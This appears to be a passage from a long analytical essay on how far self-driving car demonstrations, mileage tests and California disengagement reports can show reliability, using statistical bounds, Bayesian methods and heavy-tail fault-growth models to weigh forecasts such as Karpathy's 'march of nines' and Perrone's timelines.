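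Andrej Karpathy, who led Tesla's self-driving work from 2017 to 2022, is the best-known convert to this view. Around 2014, a friend at Google's project arranged a ride for him around Palo Alto. It was "a perfect drive", he told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, and at the time he thought the finished product was very close. He now says demonstrations leave him "extremely unimpressed".

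Some people who had seen a good drive still didn't expect quick results. Pomerleau recalled in 2015 that, at the time of the 1995 trip, his team thought fully autonomous driving was 10 to 20 years away. In 2015, he estimated that it would take another five or ten years. Waymo opened its driverless service near Phoenix to the public in 2020.

### What a fault-free drive can rule out

Suppose that Karpathy's ride was 30 miles long. A car that fails once every 1,000 miles would complete it without a fault 97 percent of the time ($0.999^{30}$). A car that fails once every 100 million miles, roughly how often human drivers have a fatal crash, would almost always complete it. A passenger who initially thought they were equally likely to be in either car should, after a perfect ride, raise the probability that they were in the better one from 50 percent to just under 51 percent, even though the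 two cars are five nines apart in reliability.

A failure would have been much more informative. The worse car has a 3 percent chance of failing during the ride and the better car 3 in 10 million, so a failure is about 100,000 times more likely in the worse car. At the 2014 Consumer Electronics Show, a self-driving Audi failed on an open stretch of freeway and a human had to take the wheel, according to The Robot Report's *Driverless car completes historic cross country trip*. Audi's car completed a 550-mile trip to the same show a year later, but that success was weaker evidence about the 2015 car than the failure was about the 2014 one.

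The rule that it takes about $3/F$ failure-free miles to show a failure rate below $F$ comes from the same reasoning, and it also limits what any fault-free drive can show. The chance of getting through $n$ miles is $(1-F)^n$, or about $e^{-Fn}$ when $F$ is small. Setting it to 5 percent gives

$$e^{-Fn} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad F = \frac{\ln 20}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After $n$ miles without a failure, the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate is $3/n$. A car with a higher failure rate would have had less than a 5 percent chance of driving that far without a failure. This doesn't mean there is a 95 percent chance that the car's failure rate is at or below $3/n$.

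| Drive without a failure | Miles | Failure rate it rules out: more than one every | Nines |
|---|---|---|---|
| One 30-mile ride | 30 | 10 miles | 1.0 |
| Stanford's desert race | 132 | 44 miles | 1.6 |
| Google's ten routes, each at the first attempt | 1,000 | 330 miles | 2.5 |
| A hundred 30-mile rides in a row | 3,000 | 1,000 miles | 3.0 |
| Kalra and Paddock's test for deaths | 275 million | 92 million miles | 7.96 |

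These bounds apply only if someone fixes the test in advance and counts every attempt. A car that fails once every 100 miles on average has a 37 percent chance of completing a 100-mile route. If the team could retry each of Google's ten routes until the car succeeded, it would need about 27 tries on average to finish them all, and could then truthfully say that the car had driven each one without intervention. Races have a similar problem because only the winner becomes famous. If 20 cars each have a 10 percent chance of finishing, there is an 88 percent chance that at least one will finish.

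A drive with some failures can still support a weaker claim. For two failures, the upper bound on the failure rate is $6.3/n$. If Delphi's two reported interventions were the only ones in its 3,400-mile drive across the continent, the drive supports a claim of no more than one failure every 540 miles, which is between two and three nines of reliability per mile.

Half an hour on the road is enough to license a teenager because a driving examiner already knows a great deal about people. Millions of earlier candidates passed the same test and went on to crash at roughly the rates in the national statistics, and the new candidate sees, reasons and fears injury much as they did. None of that applied to a self-driving prototype in 2014, so there was no good reason to interpret its perfect half-hour drive the same way.

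### How 275 million miles follows from the human death rate

Kalra and Paddock applied their formula for failure-free miles to the human death rate of 2013, 1.09 per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that a car is no worse, a developer needs

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln\left(1 - 1.09\times10^{-8}\right)} \approx \frac{2.996}{1.09\times10^{-8}} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}$$

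without a single death. Their imaginary fleet of 100 test cars would need about 12.5 years.

The test would also fail many safe cars. A car exactly as safe as a human driver would average three deaths over that distance, so it would pass only 5 percent of the time. One twice as safe would still fail 78 percent of the time. Allowing for some deaths makes the test fairer but much longer. If the car's true death rate is 20 percent below the human one, it takes about 5 billion miles to show that it is lower, and Zhao and colleagues calculate that about 43 people would die during the test.

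Deaths are the hardest outcome to test for, though. Driving 1.6 million miles without a police-reported crash would be enough to show that a car is no worse than human drivers at avoiding such crashes, and the same fleet would cover that distance in under a month. For injury crashes, the figure is 5.9 million miles, or a little over three months. A developer can therefore learn about ordinary crashes long before it learns about deaths. But a low crash rate implies a low death rate only if the car's crashes are no deadlier than those of human drivers, and a machine may well fail in ways that people don't.

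### What evidence from before the road test can change

Kalra and Paddock's calculation uses only the miles driven. Zhao and colleagues use Bayesian inference to include what engineers know about a car before it reaches a public road. The method starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and revises those probabilities as results come in. When the results contain few deaths or none, the conclusion depends heavily on the prior, and a prior chosen for mathematical convenience can make a car look safer than anyone has reason to believe.

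Their method, conservative Bayesian inference, asks for one judgement only: the probability $\theta$ that the car already meets an engineering target $\varepsilon$. It then spreads the rest of the probability in the way that is least favourable to the developer. If nobody has died, the least favourable assumption is that a car that misses the target has a death rate just above the rate $p$ that the developer wants to rule out, because such a car is the hardest to catch by testing. After $n$ miles without a death, the odds that the car meets the target are then

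$$\frac{\theta}{1-\theta}\; e^{(p-\varepsilon)n}$$

For 95 percent confidence the odds must be 19 to 1, which gives

$$n = \frac{\ln\left(19\,\frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right)}{p-\varepsilon}$$

In their example, $p$ is the human death rate and the target is a hundredth of that rate. A developer with a strong prior ($\theta = 0.9$) needs 69 million miles, a quarter of Kalra and Paddock's figure, while one with a weak prior ($\theta = 0.1$) needs 476 million.

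The formula also shows how much the result depends on the prior. When $\theta$ is just below one half, it gives 275 million miles, the same as the calculation without a prior. When $\theta = 0.95$, it gives zero, because the developer already has the confidence it wanted. A prior of 0.9 is close to that threshold, and it means being 90 percent sure, before any test on public roads, that the car will kill people at one hundredth of the human rate.

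A good demonstration can't justify that belief. Zhao and colleagues suggest supporting it with simulation and, above all, a separate safety system that doesn't rely on machine learning. Such a system might only bring the car to a safe stop, so it could be simple enough for engineers to check with the methods they use for other safety-critical software, which don't work for neural networks. Even so, the researchers say that supporting a prior strong enough for the reliability people want from these cars is an unsolved problem. Stopping also isn't always safe, and a simple system can react only to dangers that its own sensors detect.

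If deaths occur during the test, the conservative method requires far more miles than the others, 10 to 20 times as many with 43 deaths. It works best for modest claims. To show a failure rate below one in 1,000 miles, a developer with strong prior confidence that the car meets a target of one in 10,000 needs fewer than 1,000 miles of testing, compared with about 3,000 without that confidence. At three nines, prior knowledge therefore saves a few weeks of driving with a single car. At eight nines it could save a whole fleet years of driving, but almost nobody knows enough to justify that confidence.

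### Chosen roads, safety drivers and new software

All of these calculations assume that the test resembles the driving the car will later do, but whoever arranges a demonstration picks the road, the weather and the time of day. Suppose a car fails once every 100 miles in town and once every 100,000 miles on the freeway. If its owners do a tenth of their driving in town and the rest on freeways, they will see a failure about once every 1,000 miles. The same car has a 97 percent chance of completing a 3,400-mile freeway trip without a failure. A company that later runs the car only on freeways can fairly use that result, but it doesn't support a forecast about cars that go anywhere.

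A test with a safety driver measures the car and the human together. If a car gets into a dangerous situation once every 10,000 miles and the safety driver prevents a crash 99 times out of 100, the pair will crash once every million miles, which is better than the human rate for police-reported crashes. Without the driver, the car would crash once every 10,000 miles, and the share of miles driven without a crash would fall from 99.9999 to 99.99 percent.

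If safety drivers pay less attention as the car improves, as Zhao and colleagues warn, they will catch a smaller share of its mistakes. If the car in the example becomes ten times safer, gaining a full nine, while its driver's rescue rate drops from 99 to 90 percent, the pair still crash once every million miles, and an outside observer would see no progress. A nervous driver may also make the car look less reliable than it is by often taking over when it would have coped.

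A test with no one in the front seat may still involve human help. Karpathy told Patel that driverless companies have in a sense moved the person "to somewhere where you can't see them", meaning the remote assistance staff. He added that he didn't know how Waymo's system works in detail, so his remark is more useful as a reason to ask whether a driverless ride had remote help than as evidence about Waymo.

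Software updates limit how long any of this evidence stays useful. A count of 275 million miles applies to one version of the car, and no developer goes 12.5 years without changing its software. If Kalra and Paddock's fleet received a new version every month, each version would drive about 1.8 million miles. A month with no crashes would show, at best, that the version crashes no more than once every 600,000 miles. That is close to the human rate for police-reported crashes, but more than two nines short of the human rate for deaths.

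Developers usually assume that a new version is at least as good as the old one, and they are probably right most of the time. But an update can make a car much worse, and Zhao and colleagues point out that a statistical forecast based on earlier versions would not show this until the next failure. They allow an exception when a simple safety system prevents most of the crashes and stays the same, because the car's overall crash rate may then hold roughly steady while the learned software around it changes. Otherwise, a developer who wants clean evidence has to stop updating the software, and so keep driving on public roads with faults it already knows how to fix.

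## Does each further nine cost the same, or more?

Engineers improve a self-driving car's software by driving the car until it fails, finding and fixing the fault, and then driving it until it fails again. Whether the step from 99.9 to 99.99 percent is harder than the one before depends on how much driving and fixing each nine takes, and experienced people disagree about that.

Karpathy told Patel that a demo that works 90 percent of the time has only the first nine, and that each further nine takes the same amount of work. He called this a "march of nines". In his five years at Tesla, the team got through "maybe three nines or two nines", which is one every 20 to 30 months. He didn't say which failures he was counting and wasn't sure of the number, so this is an insider's impression rather than a measurement.

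Besides the folklore that each nine takes equal work, Kelly reports in The Technium that some technologists think each nine takes ten times as much effort as the last. Under that rule, the next nine always takes about nine times as much effort as all the earlier ones combined. Kelly himself forecasts that Waymo, which he says has spent about $25 billion, needs at least another decade and another $25 billion before one person can look after 100,000 cars. That forecast fits the equal-work rule only if Waymo has as many nines left to gain as it has already gained. Under the tenfold rule, another $25 billion wouldn't pay for even one more nine.

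Philip Koopman, a safety engineer at Carnegie Mellon, argues that repeatedly driving a car and fixing its failures may stop improving it before it is safe enough. *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing*, a summary of a paper he presented in June 2018, attributes this to a heavy tail, meaning very many kinds of event, each extremely rare, that together cause a large share of all failures. Koopman doesn't estimate the cost of each further nine.

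Some of this disagreement comes from whether people measure the cost per nine or the cost per prevented failure. Each added nine cuts the failure rate tenfold, but over 100,000 miles, going from 99 to 99.9 percent reliability per mile prevents 900 failures, while going from 99.9 to 99.99 percent prevents only 90. If the two steps cost the same, the cost per nine is constant, but the cost per prevented failure rises tenfold.

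### If every fault is equally common

Suppose a car has $N$ faults, each of which causes a failure at the same rate $r$ per mile, and engineers fix each fault for good the first time they see it. A given fault stays hidden for $T$ miles with probability $e^{-rT}$, so about $Ne^{-rT}$ faults remain after $T$ miles of testing. Each still causes failures at rate $r$, which makes the car's failure rate

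$$\lambda(T) = N r\, e^{-rT}$$

Cutting this rate tenfold takes an additional distance $\Delta T$ for which $e^{-r\Delta T} = 0.1$, so

$$\Delta T = \frac{\ln 10}{r} \approx \frac{2.3}{r}$$

This distance doesn't depend on how reliable the car already is. If a car has 1,000 faults that each cause a failure once every million miles, it starts at one failure every 1,000 miles and gains a nine every 2.3 million miles. Engineers also have fewer faults to fix each time, with 900 for the first nine, 90 for the second and 9 for the third.

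Software engineers have long used models of this kind, called reliability growth models, to forecast failures from past ones. *Selecting Best Software Reliability Growth Models* (2020) describes an early one by Jelinski and Moranda, in which every bug adds the same amount to the failure rate and engineers remove one bug after each failure. The Goel-Okumoto model in the same paper gives the expected number of failures by time $t$ as $a(1-e^{-bt})$. Its derivative is the formula above, where $a$ is the number of faults and $b$ is the rate of each.

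Equal rates are a poor assumption for driving. Badly marked lanes and people carrying disco balls may both confuse a car, but it will encounter badly marked lanes far more often.

### If most faults are very rare

The faults can be sorted into bands, with the faults in each band ten times rarer than those in the band before. After $T$ miles, the engineers have seen most faults that occur more often than once every $T$ miles and few of the rarer ones. Driving ten times as far lets them find and fix roughly one more band. How much this lowers the failure rate depends on how much the rarer bands contribute to it.

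In a heavy tail, each band contributes a fixed fraction, $10^{-a}$, of what the previous band contributed. If $a = 1$, the fraction is a tenth. If $a = 0.5$, it is nearly a third, because the rarer faults are much more numerous. In terms of individual faults, the number with rates near $r$ is proportional to $r^{a-2}$. Adding up the rates of those that survive $T$ miles gives

$$\lambda(T) \propto \int_0^\infty r \cdot r^{a-2}\, e^{-rT}\, dr \;\propto\; T^{-a}$$

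To gain a nine, the total test mileage must grow from $T_1$ to $T_2$, where

$$\left(\frac{T_2}{T_1}\right)^{-a} = \frac{1}{10} \quad\Rightarrow\quad \frac{T_2}{T_1} = 10^{1/a}$$

Each further nine therefore multiplies the total mileage by 10 if $a = 1$ and by 100 if $a = 0.5$. The miles needed to prove a low failure rate rise tenfold with each nine, so when $a$ is below 1, finding the faults comes to take more miles than proving they are gone.

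The table compares three cars that, after a million miles of testing, each fail once every 1,000 miles. In the first car, each remaining fault causes a failure once every million miles.

| Faults | Test miles at four nines | Test miles at five nines | Faults fixed for the fourth nine | Faults fixed for the fifth nine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally common | 3.3 million | 5.6 million | 900 | 90 |
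| Heavy tail, $a = 1$ | 10 million | 100 million | 2,300 | 2,300 |
| Heavy tail, $a = 0.5$ | 100 million | 10 billion | 18,000 | 180,000 |

When $a = 1$, Karpathy and Koopman can both be right. Engineers fix the same number of faults for every nine, so each nine feels like the same amount of work, but the cars must drive ten times as far to find those faults as they did for the previous nine. The same happens if each fault is a fixed percentage rarer than the one before, the pattern named in the title of *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates* (2016). For example, if each fault is 1 percent rarer than the last, engineers must fix 229 faults for every nine.

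When $a = 0.5$, each nine takes ten times as many fixes as the last, which matches the harsher rule that Kelly attributes to some technologists. But the number of fixes is only a rough guide to effort. A fault that has appeared once in a billion miles may be much harder to diagnose than one that appears every day, while better tools may let engineers fix a hundred faults with the effort they once needed for one.

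### Nines at even intervals

Rising mileage doesn't have to mean slower progress if the fleet grows. If a developer's total test mileage doubles every $D$ years, each nine takes

$$\frac{D \log_2 10}{a} \approx \frac{3.3\,D}{a} \text{ years}$$

Suppose a company has driven a million miles, its cars fail once every 1,000 miles, and its total mileage doubles every year. With $a = 1$, the company reaches four nines after 3.3 years, five after 6.6 and six after ten, when it has driven about a billion miles. With $a = 0.5$, each further nine takes 6.6 years. If the company instead drove only a million more miles each year, it would take about nine years to reach four nines and about 99 to reach five, even with $a = 1$.

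Karpathy could therefore have seen steady progress at Tesla whichever model is right, because Tesla was selling more cars every year. That progress is a reason to expect more only while the mileage keeps multiplying. A company that had driven a billion miles and doubled its total every year would, within 13 years, be driving as many miles a year as everyone in the United States does now. With $a = 0.5$, it would have gained only two nines by then.

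Musk accepts the long tail but draws a different conclusion from it. In January 2026 he wrote that safe driving without supervision needs roughly 10 billion miles of training data, because "reality has a super long tail of complexity", according to CleanTechnica's *Does Tesla Need Another Year of Self-Driving Training?* (2026). He had earlier put the figure at 6 billion, according to Electrek. By early that January, Tesla's cars had driven just over 7 billion miles with the company's driver assistance system. Carscoops reported in May that they had passed 10 billion, though unsupervised driving still seemed a long way off.

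With a heavy tail, a mileage target makes sense only with a target failure rate and a value for $a$, and Musk's post contained neither. Going from 7 billion miles to 10 billion would cut the failure rate by 30 percent if $a = 1$ and by 16 percent if $a = 0.5$. Even if $a = 1$, another nine after that would take 90 billion more miles, or ten years at Tesla's pace in early 2026. This calculation assumes that every supervised mile can reveal a fault, which is optimistic, because a fault may go unnoticed when the human takes over early or when nothing bad happens.

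### A billion miles and 100,000 surprises

Koopman (2018) illustrated the problem in *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop, with a hypothetical car that once every million miles encounters a "surprise", something it handles unsafely. The car's developer tests it for a billion miles.

In his first case, there are 100 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 million miles. The test produces each kind about ten times. The chance of missing a given kind is $e^{-10}$, or about 1 in 22,000, so the developer will almost certainly see all 100 and, with luck, fix them.

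In the second case there are 100,000 kinds of surprise, each occurring once every 100 billion miles. The car still has a surprise every million miles, the same rate as the first car. But a billion miles of driving reveals only 995 of the kinds, about 1 percent. If the developer fixes all 995, 99,005 remain, and the distance between surprises rises from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

In both cases, every nine takes the same number of miles, 230 million for the first car and 230 billion for the second, because all the faults within each case are equally common. Later nines take more miles only when a car has both common and rare faults, as real cars surely do. Suppose a car has 100 common faults that together cause a failure every 10,000 miles, plus Koopman's 100,000 rare ones. After only 4.6 million miles of testing, the common faults are nearly gone and the car fails about once every 500,000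 miles, a gain of 1.7 nines. The rare faults alone still cause a failure every million miles, and moving well beyond that takes hundreds of billions of miles. A forecaster who extrapolated from the first few million miles would greatly underestimate the testing needed for later nines.

A developer can tell which of Koopman's cases it is in by counting repeats. Suppose it records all 1,000 or so surprises in the billion miles before fixing any. In the first case, they come from 100 causes, and nearly every surprise shares its cause with others. In the second, about 990 have causes that appear only once. The share of surprises whose cause appears only once is a good estimate of how much of the failure rate comes from causes nobody has seen yet, a result I. J. Good and Alan Turing worked out during the Second World War. If almost every new failure is unlike all the earlier ones, fixing failures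 one at a time won't help much more.

In 2018, Koopman put a question mark after "Heavy Tail Distribution" on his slide and didn't claim to have measured the tail. By 2026 he was more confident. In *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety*, he writes that companies have learned, after spending tens of billions of dollars, that there are too many rare cases to catch them all. He says the useful question is whether a developer can catch enough of them for people to accept the remaining risk, and he thinks this could easily take another decade, if it is possible. His evidence is mostly recalls and news reports about driverless taxis, which show that the cars still fail in unusual situations but can't show how heavy the tail is.

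### Fixes that fail, and examples too rare to learn from

Both formulas assume that a fix always works and never causes a new fault. Reliability engineers call this assumption perfect debugging, and many of their models drop it. Some of the models in *New Failure Rate Model for Iterative Software Development Life Cycle Process* (2019) include a probability that a fix fails and another that it introduces a new fault. *Applicability of Software Reliability Growth Models to Open Source Software* (2022) describes a class of "infinite" models, which assume that software can never be free of faults because removing old ones can add new ones.

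If a fix works with probability $p$ and adds an equally common fault with probability $q$, a nine takes $2.3/((p-q)r)$ miles instead of $2.3/r$. With $p = 0.9$ and $q = 0.2$, that is a modest increase of 43 percent. New faults can do much more damage in a heavy tail, because each fix gains so little. In Koopman's second case, the 995 fixes together remove about one surprise per 100 million miles. A single new fault that causes a failure once every 100 million miles would cancel the benefit of the billion-mile test, and the developer probably wouldn't notice it for tens of millions of miles.

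Learned software also makes failures harder to fix, because engineers can't simply correct a faulty line of code. They add training examples and hope the car's behaviour changes. Koopman cites a Wired report from March 2026 about a school district that tried and failed to help Waymo train its cars to stop for school buses. He suspects the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one network handles everything from sensor data to driving decisions, but calls this speculation. Because school buses are common, as Tech Brew pointed out in February 2026, the failure is better evidence that some fixes don't work than that the tail of rare situations is heavy.

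Rare examples are hard to learn from for a statistical reason. A neural network learns by averaging over many samples to estimate which change to its parameters would improve its performance. Liu and Feng (2022), in *"Curse of rarity" for autonomous vehicles*, consider a case in which only a small share $\rho$ of the samples, such as near misses and crashes, are critical for safety. The other samples add random noise to the estimate but, on average, no information about safety. Liu and Feng prove that if the noise is equally large in both kinds of sample, discarding the ordinary ones reduces the variance of the estimate by a factor of at least $1/\rho$, which is a million if one sample in a million is critical.

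The same assumptions imply how much driving each nine takes. The useful signal is proportional to $\rho$, and the noise after $n$ samples is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n}$, so the number of samples needed to detect the signal is proportional to $1/\rho^2$. If the developer trains only on the critical samples, the number needed is proportional to $1/\rho$. If the moments from which the car can still learn become ten times rarer with every nine, each nine takes a hundred times as much driving as the one before in the first case and ten times as much in the second. These are the same multiples as for $a = 0.5$ and $a = 1$.

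Liu and Feng say that equal noise is most plausible early in training, when the network's parameters are still close to random. A mature network makes few errors on an empty road, so ordinary miles should add much less noise by the time a developer is working on its fifth nine. Picking out the critical samples is also difficult. The network must be trained on near misses in which the car did the right thing as well as on crashes, and much of the recording before a crash may contain nothing dangerous. Laura Major, the chief executive of the driverless taxi company Motional, said in January 2026 that less than 1 percent of the data her fleet collects is useful, according to Tech Brew. Her company built a system to find the useful data automatically, which reduces the training and labelling required but not the driving.

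### What could beat a heavy tail

The number of kinds of surprise depends on how broadly the car generalises. A system that memorises scenes would treat a man with a disco ball and a woman with a mirror as separate surprises, but one that recognises people carrying shiny objects as a single category could learn both from one example. Suppose Koopman's 100,000 kinds fall into 100 families of 1,000, and the car can handle a whole family after seeing one member. The second case then becomes the first, and a billion miles is enough. With 1,000 families of 100, the same test would remove 63 percent of the surprises and leave one every 2.7 million miles.

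The disco ball example comes from Ed Olson, the chief executive of the self-driving company May Mobility. He told Tech Brew that trying to collect every rare case "doesn't work very well", because new ones keep appearing, whereas a 16-year-old who has just finished driving lessons can reason through a situation they have never seen. He thinks a car that could do this would need far less data than the hundreds of millions of miles that memorising requires. Patel similarly told Karpathy that much of the decade went into basic perception and common sense, which large AI models now supply from the start. Karpathy wasn't convinced, because those models still make mistakes and have many gaps. Olson and Patel give good reasons why later nines might take less work than earlier ones, but neither offered failure rates to show that they do.

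Engineers can also shorten the search by simulating rare events instead of waiting for them. A simulator can make dangerous lane changes a thousand times more common than they are on the road, and engineers can then count each resulting crash as a thousandth of a crash to recover the true rate. This method is called importance sampling, and Liu and Feng warn that its error can grow exponentially with the number of variables. Most such tests have therefore covered only short scenes with a few other road users. Koopman objected in 2018 that simulation "only tests things you have thought of". It can make known rare events very easy to test, but his 99,005 unseen surprises would remain undiscovered unless the simulator produced them by accident or from a general description of what can go wrong.

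The car could also detect that a situation is unfamiliar and stop or ask for help. Unlike the other methods, this doesn't require anyone to know what the surprises are. If the car recognised 90 percent of the surprises and could always stop safely, it would gain one nine at once, and recognising 99 percent would add two. Koopman argued for such detection in 2018, but wrote in 2026 that it is far from solved, because machine learning tends to be overconfident in the cases it has not learned.

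False alarms limit the method too. A car that stops for no good reason once every 1,000 miles, and has a real surprise once every million, makes 1,000 needless stops for every useful one. Someone has to deal with those stops, which is why Koopman regards remote assistance as the industry's actual answer to the heavy tail. He says companies have "already admitted defeat" on handling every rare case automatically. That is a strong way to put it, since a company can use remote staff and still need them less every year. But a driverless service's reliability does depend partly on human work, and a company can gain a nine by hiring people as well as by improving its software.

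### A timeline built on an assumed exponent

In *A Comprehensive Mathematical and System-Level Analysis of Autonomous Vehicle Timelines* (2024), Paul Perrone, who founded and runs a robotics company, used the heavy-tail formula to forecast when driverless vehicles will reach broad commercial use. He predicts 2029 for mines and industrial sites, 2067 for private cars, 2081 for taxis and 2253 for highway trucks.

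His failure rate after $t$ test miles is $\lambda = \alpha t^{-\beta} s$. The exponent $\beta$ plays the same part as $a$ above, $\alpha$ sets the starting level, and $s$ is the average number of deaths in a fatal crash. Setting $\lambda$ to one death per 100 million miles, roughly the human rate, gives the mileage

$$R = \left(\frac{\alpha s}{10^{-8}}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

For taxis, Perrone uses $\alpha = 0.0001$, $\beta = 0.4$ and $s = 2$, which gives 57 billion miles. He divides by a billion test miles a year and multiplies by 0.9, because city taxis face slightly less variety than private cars, to get 51 years. He then adds nine months for a final test without failures and five years for production and regulation. Some of the testing could happen during a separate wait for faster computers, but for taxis the testing takes longer than the wait.

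The human death rate is one of the few inputs based on data. Perrone assumes values for $\alpha$ and $\beta$, although he says $\alpha$ should come from test data. He also assumes the complexity and severity scores and the figure of a billion miles a year, which counts simulated miles the same as real ones. He calls the results rough estimates and invites others to replace his constants with measured ones.

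Perrone's estimate depends heavily on the exponent $\beta$. He considers 0.3 to 0.5 a reasonable range and uses 0.4. Using 0.5 instead would cut his estimate of 51 years of testing for taxis to about four months, while 0.3 would raise it to 195,000 years. Raising $\alpha$ to 0.01, which he considers plausible for a less mature system, would multiply the mileage by 100,000.

The exponent also magnifies errors in the other inputs. Perrone's date for trucks is 2253 mainly because he assumes five deaths in each fatal truck crash, which multiplies the testing time by $5^{2.5}$, or about 56. NHTSA's figures for 2024 imply about 1.1 deaths per fatal crash for all vehicles. Truck crashes may be deadlier than average, but using the average in his formula cuts the testing time for trucks from 224 years to about five. Taxis finish 14 years after private cars for a similar reason, even though he treats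 their driving as the simpler task.

The computing part of the model is no more reliable. Perrone starts from a planning method whose computation doubles with each additional road user, and he assumes 60 road users around a private car. He then multiplies the result by five assumed factors to account for the shortcuts that real systems take. This gives a 34-year wait for private cars, but assuming five fewer road users would shorten it by about 12 years.

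Waymo's paid driverless rides don't directly contradict his dates, because he considers a service with narrow limits and substantial remote help closer to a pilot. The model shows how a heavy tail could delay universal driverless cars for decades. But its dates depend on the chosen exponent, and a forecaster who wanted driverless taxis fully tested by 2026 could have chosen $\beta = 0.5$ and got that date from the same formula.

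## Did early gains in road tests predict the later ones?

Perrone's dates depended on an exponent that he had to assume. The public data that come closest to measuring it are the disengagement reports that companies filed each year with the California DMV. Claims Journal (2020) called these reports a selective snapshot, but also the only standardised measure of the technology available to the American public. Waymo's are the most useful because they start early and cover millions of miles.

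### Waymo's record in California

| Reporting year, to November | Test miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 (14 months) | 424,331 | 341 | 1,244 |
| 2016 | 635,868 | 124 | 5,128 |
| 2017 | 352,000 | 63 | 5,595 |
| 2018 | 1.26 million | 114 | 11,017 |
| 2019 | 1.45 million | 110 | about 13,200 |
| 2020 | 640,000 | 21 | about 30,000 |
| 2021 | 2.3 million | 292 | about 7,900 |
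| 2025 | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 |

The first two rows come from Waymo (2016), the 2017 and 2018 rates from Waymo (2019), and the 2018 mileage from Automotive Fleet. In *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data*, Min, Hong and colleagues counted 224 disengagements in 2.71 million miles over 2018 and 2019, which leaves about 110 for 2019. The counts and rates for 2020 and 2021 come from a news report on techyes. The report also gives 7,200 miles per disengagement for 2021, which doesn't match its rate of 0.126 per 1,000 miles. The 2025 figures come from *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release by the campaign group Consumer Watchdog, which also says Waymo did better in 2025 than in 2024. The table omits 2022 to 2024.

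If each disengagement counts as a failure, Waymo took about three years to go from 99.9 to 99.99 percent reliability per mile, improving 8.9-fold from 1,244 miles per disengagement to 11,017. Reaching 99.999 percent would have required 100,000 miles per disengagement, and seven years later Waymo was at 19,234. The disengagement reports begin too late to cover the step from 100 miles to 1,000, so we can't tell from them whether that step was faster.

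Some of the ups and downs are due to chance. The figure for 2020 is based on only 21 disengagements, so the true average could plausibly have been anywhere from 20,000 to 49,000 miles per disengagement. The small gain between 2016 and 2017 could also be luck, but the drop in 2021 is much too large to be explained by chance.

### A forecast from the first two reports

In January 2017 a forecaster had only the figures for 2015 and 2016, which showed a 4.12-fold gain in a year. Assuming the same gain every year gives

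$$M(t) = 5{,}128 \times 4.12^{\,t-2016}$$

miles per disengagement in year $t$. This reaches 500,000 miles after $\ln(97.5)/\ln(4.12) \approx 3.2$ years. Counting from the middle of the 2016 reporting year, that is around August 2019, a few months ahead of the driverless cars that executives had promised for 2020.

The target of 500,000 miles is close to the human rate for police-reported crashes, which was one every 533,000 miles in NHTSA's 2024 figures. A far easier benchmark comes from a study of human ride-hail drivers in San Francisco, who had a crash of some kind every 15,414 miles (cited in Jäger, Krolo and Jäger, 2025, *Approach for a reliability proof of autonomous vehicles compared to human drivers*). With that target, the forecaster would have predicted reaching it in 2017, and Waymo's figure would have passed it in 2020. Neither crash rate is a really fair comparison for disengagements,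 because most disengagements would not have ended in a crash.

The forecast was too high from the start. The forecast for 2017 was 21,000 miles per disengagement, but Waymo reported 5,595. For 2020, the best year in the table, the forecast was 1.5 million, 49 times what Waymo reported.

A forecaster who repeated the exercise every year, using the latest two reports, would have done no better. The projected date for reaching 500,000 miles would have moved to 2068 after the 2017 report, 2024 after the next, then 2039, then 2023. After the 2021 report, the projection would never have reached 500,000 miles.

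A careful reader of Waymo's 2016 report could have predicted that progress would slow, because the report divided disengagements into two kinds. Failures the car detected in itself fell by 89 percent, from 0.64 to 0.07 per 1,000 miles. Most of these involved lost communication between the main and back-up systems (a broken wire, for example), odd readings from the accelerometers or GPS, or anomalies in the monitoring of steering and brakes. Takeovers by safety drivers fell by only 19 percent, from 0.16 to 0.13 per 1,000 miles.

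So nearly all of the fourfold gain came from faults that Waymo had by then almost eliminated. Even if it had eliminated all of them, its drivers would still have taken over once every 7,700 miles. To reach 21,000 miles in 2017, takeovers would have had to fall by almost two thirds in a year. Extrapolating from takeovers alone gives 500,000 miles per takeover in 2036. Takeovers are probably the better guide to driverless operation, since each one happened because a person judged that the car was not driving safely.

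The causes listed for the following year fit this explanation. Waymo attributed 51 disengagements to "software discrepancies" in 2016 and nine in 2017, a fall of about two thirds per mile. Disengagements caused by the car misperceiving something fell from 20 to 16, according to figures in The Robot Report, but Waymo drove little more than half as far in 2017, so their rate per mile rose by 44 percent. Unwanted manoeuvres also became slightly more frequent per mile. These counts are small, and the increases may be chance, but they show no sign of another fourfold gain.

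### Why the count doesn't settle the question

Waymo decided which disengagements to report. In its 2016 report, it said that its cars switched out of automated driving many thousands of times a year, mostly for routine reasons. It reported 124 of these disengagements. After a safety driver took over, engineers replayed the event in a simulator, with thousands of variations in speed and timing, to judge how dangerous it had been. This is a sensible way to find the dangerous cases, but it made the official count depend on the company's own simulator and its view of what mattered for safety.

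Other companies counted disengagements differently. Robohub's *What do California disengagement reports tell us?* (2019) called disengagements a "messy" statistic because different teams report different things. The California DMV said the 2018 reports weren't intended for comparing companies or drawing broad conclusions about the technology. In 2025 Zoox reported 60,682 miles per disengagement, three times Waymo's figure. Nuro, which supplies self-driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxis, reported 646, down from 2,044 the year before. A change in what Nuro was testing seems at least as likely to explain the drop as worse software.

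The test roads also got harder. In 2016 Waymo did most of its California testing on suburban streets in and around Mountain View, and later it tested heavily in San Francisco. Suppose a car disengages every 20,000 miles in the suburbs and every 5,000 miles in the city, and does 90 percent of its driving in the suburbs. It averages one disengagement about every 15,400 miles. Now suppose the car becomes twice as good everywhere, while the company moves 90 percent of the driving into the city. The average drops to about 10,800 miles, which is 30 percent lower even though the car improved on every street.

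According to techyes, Waymo said its disengagements rose in 2021 because it had introduced a new vehicle. The new sensors and body may have undone earlier gains for a while, even if the company had learned a great deal from the old car.

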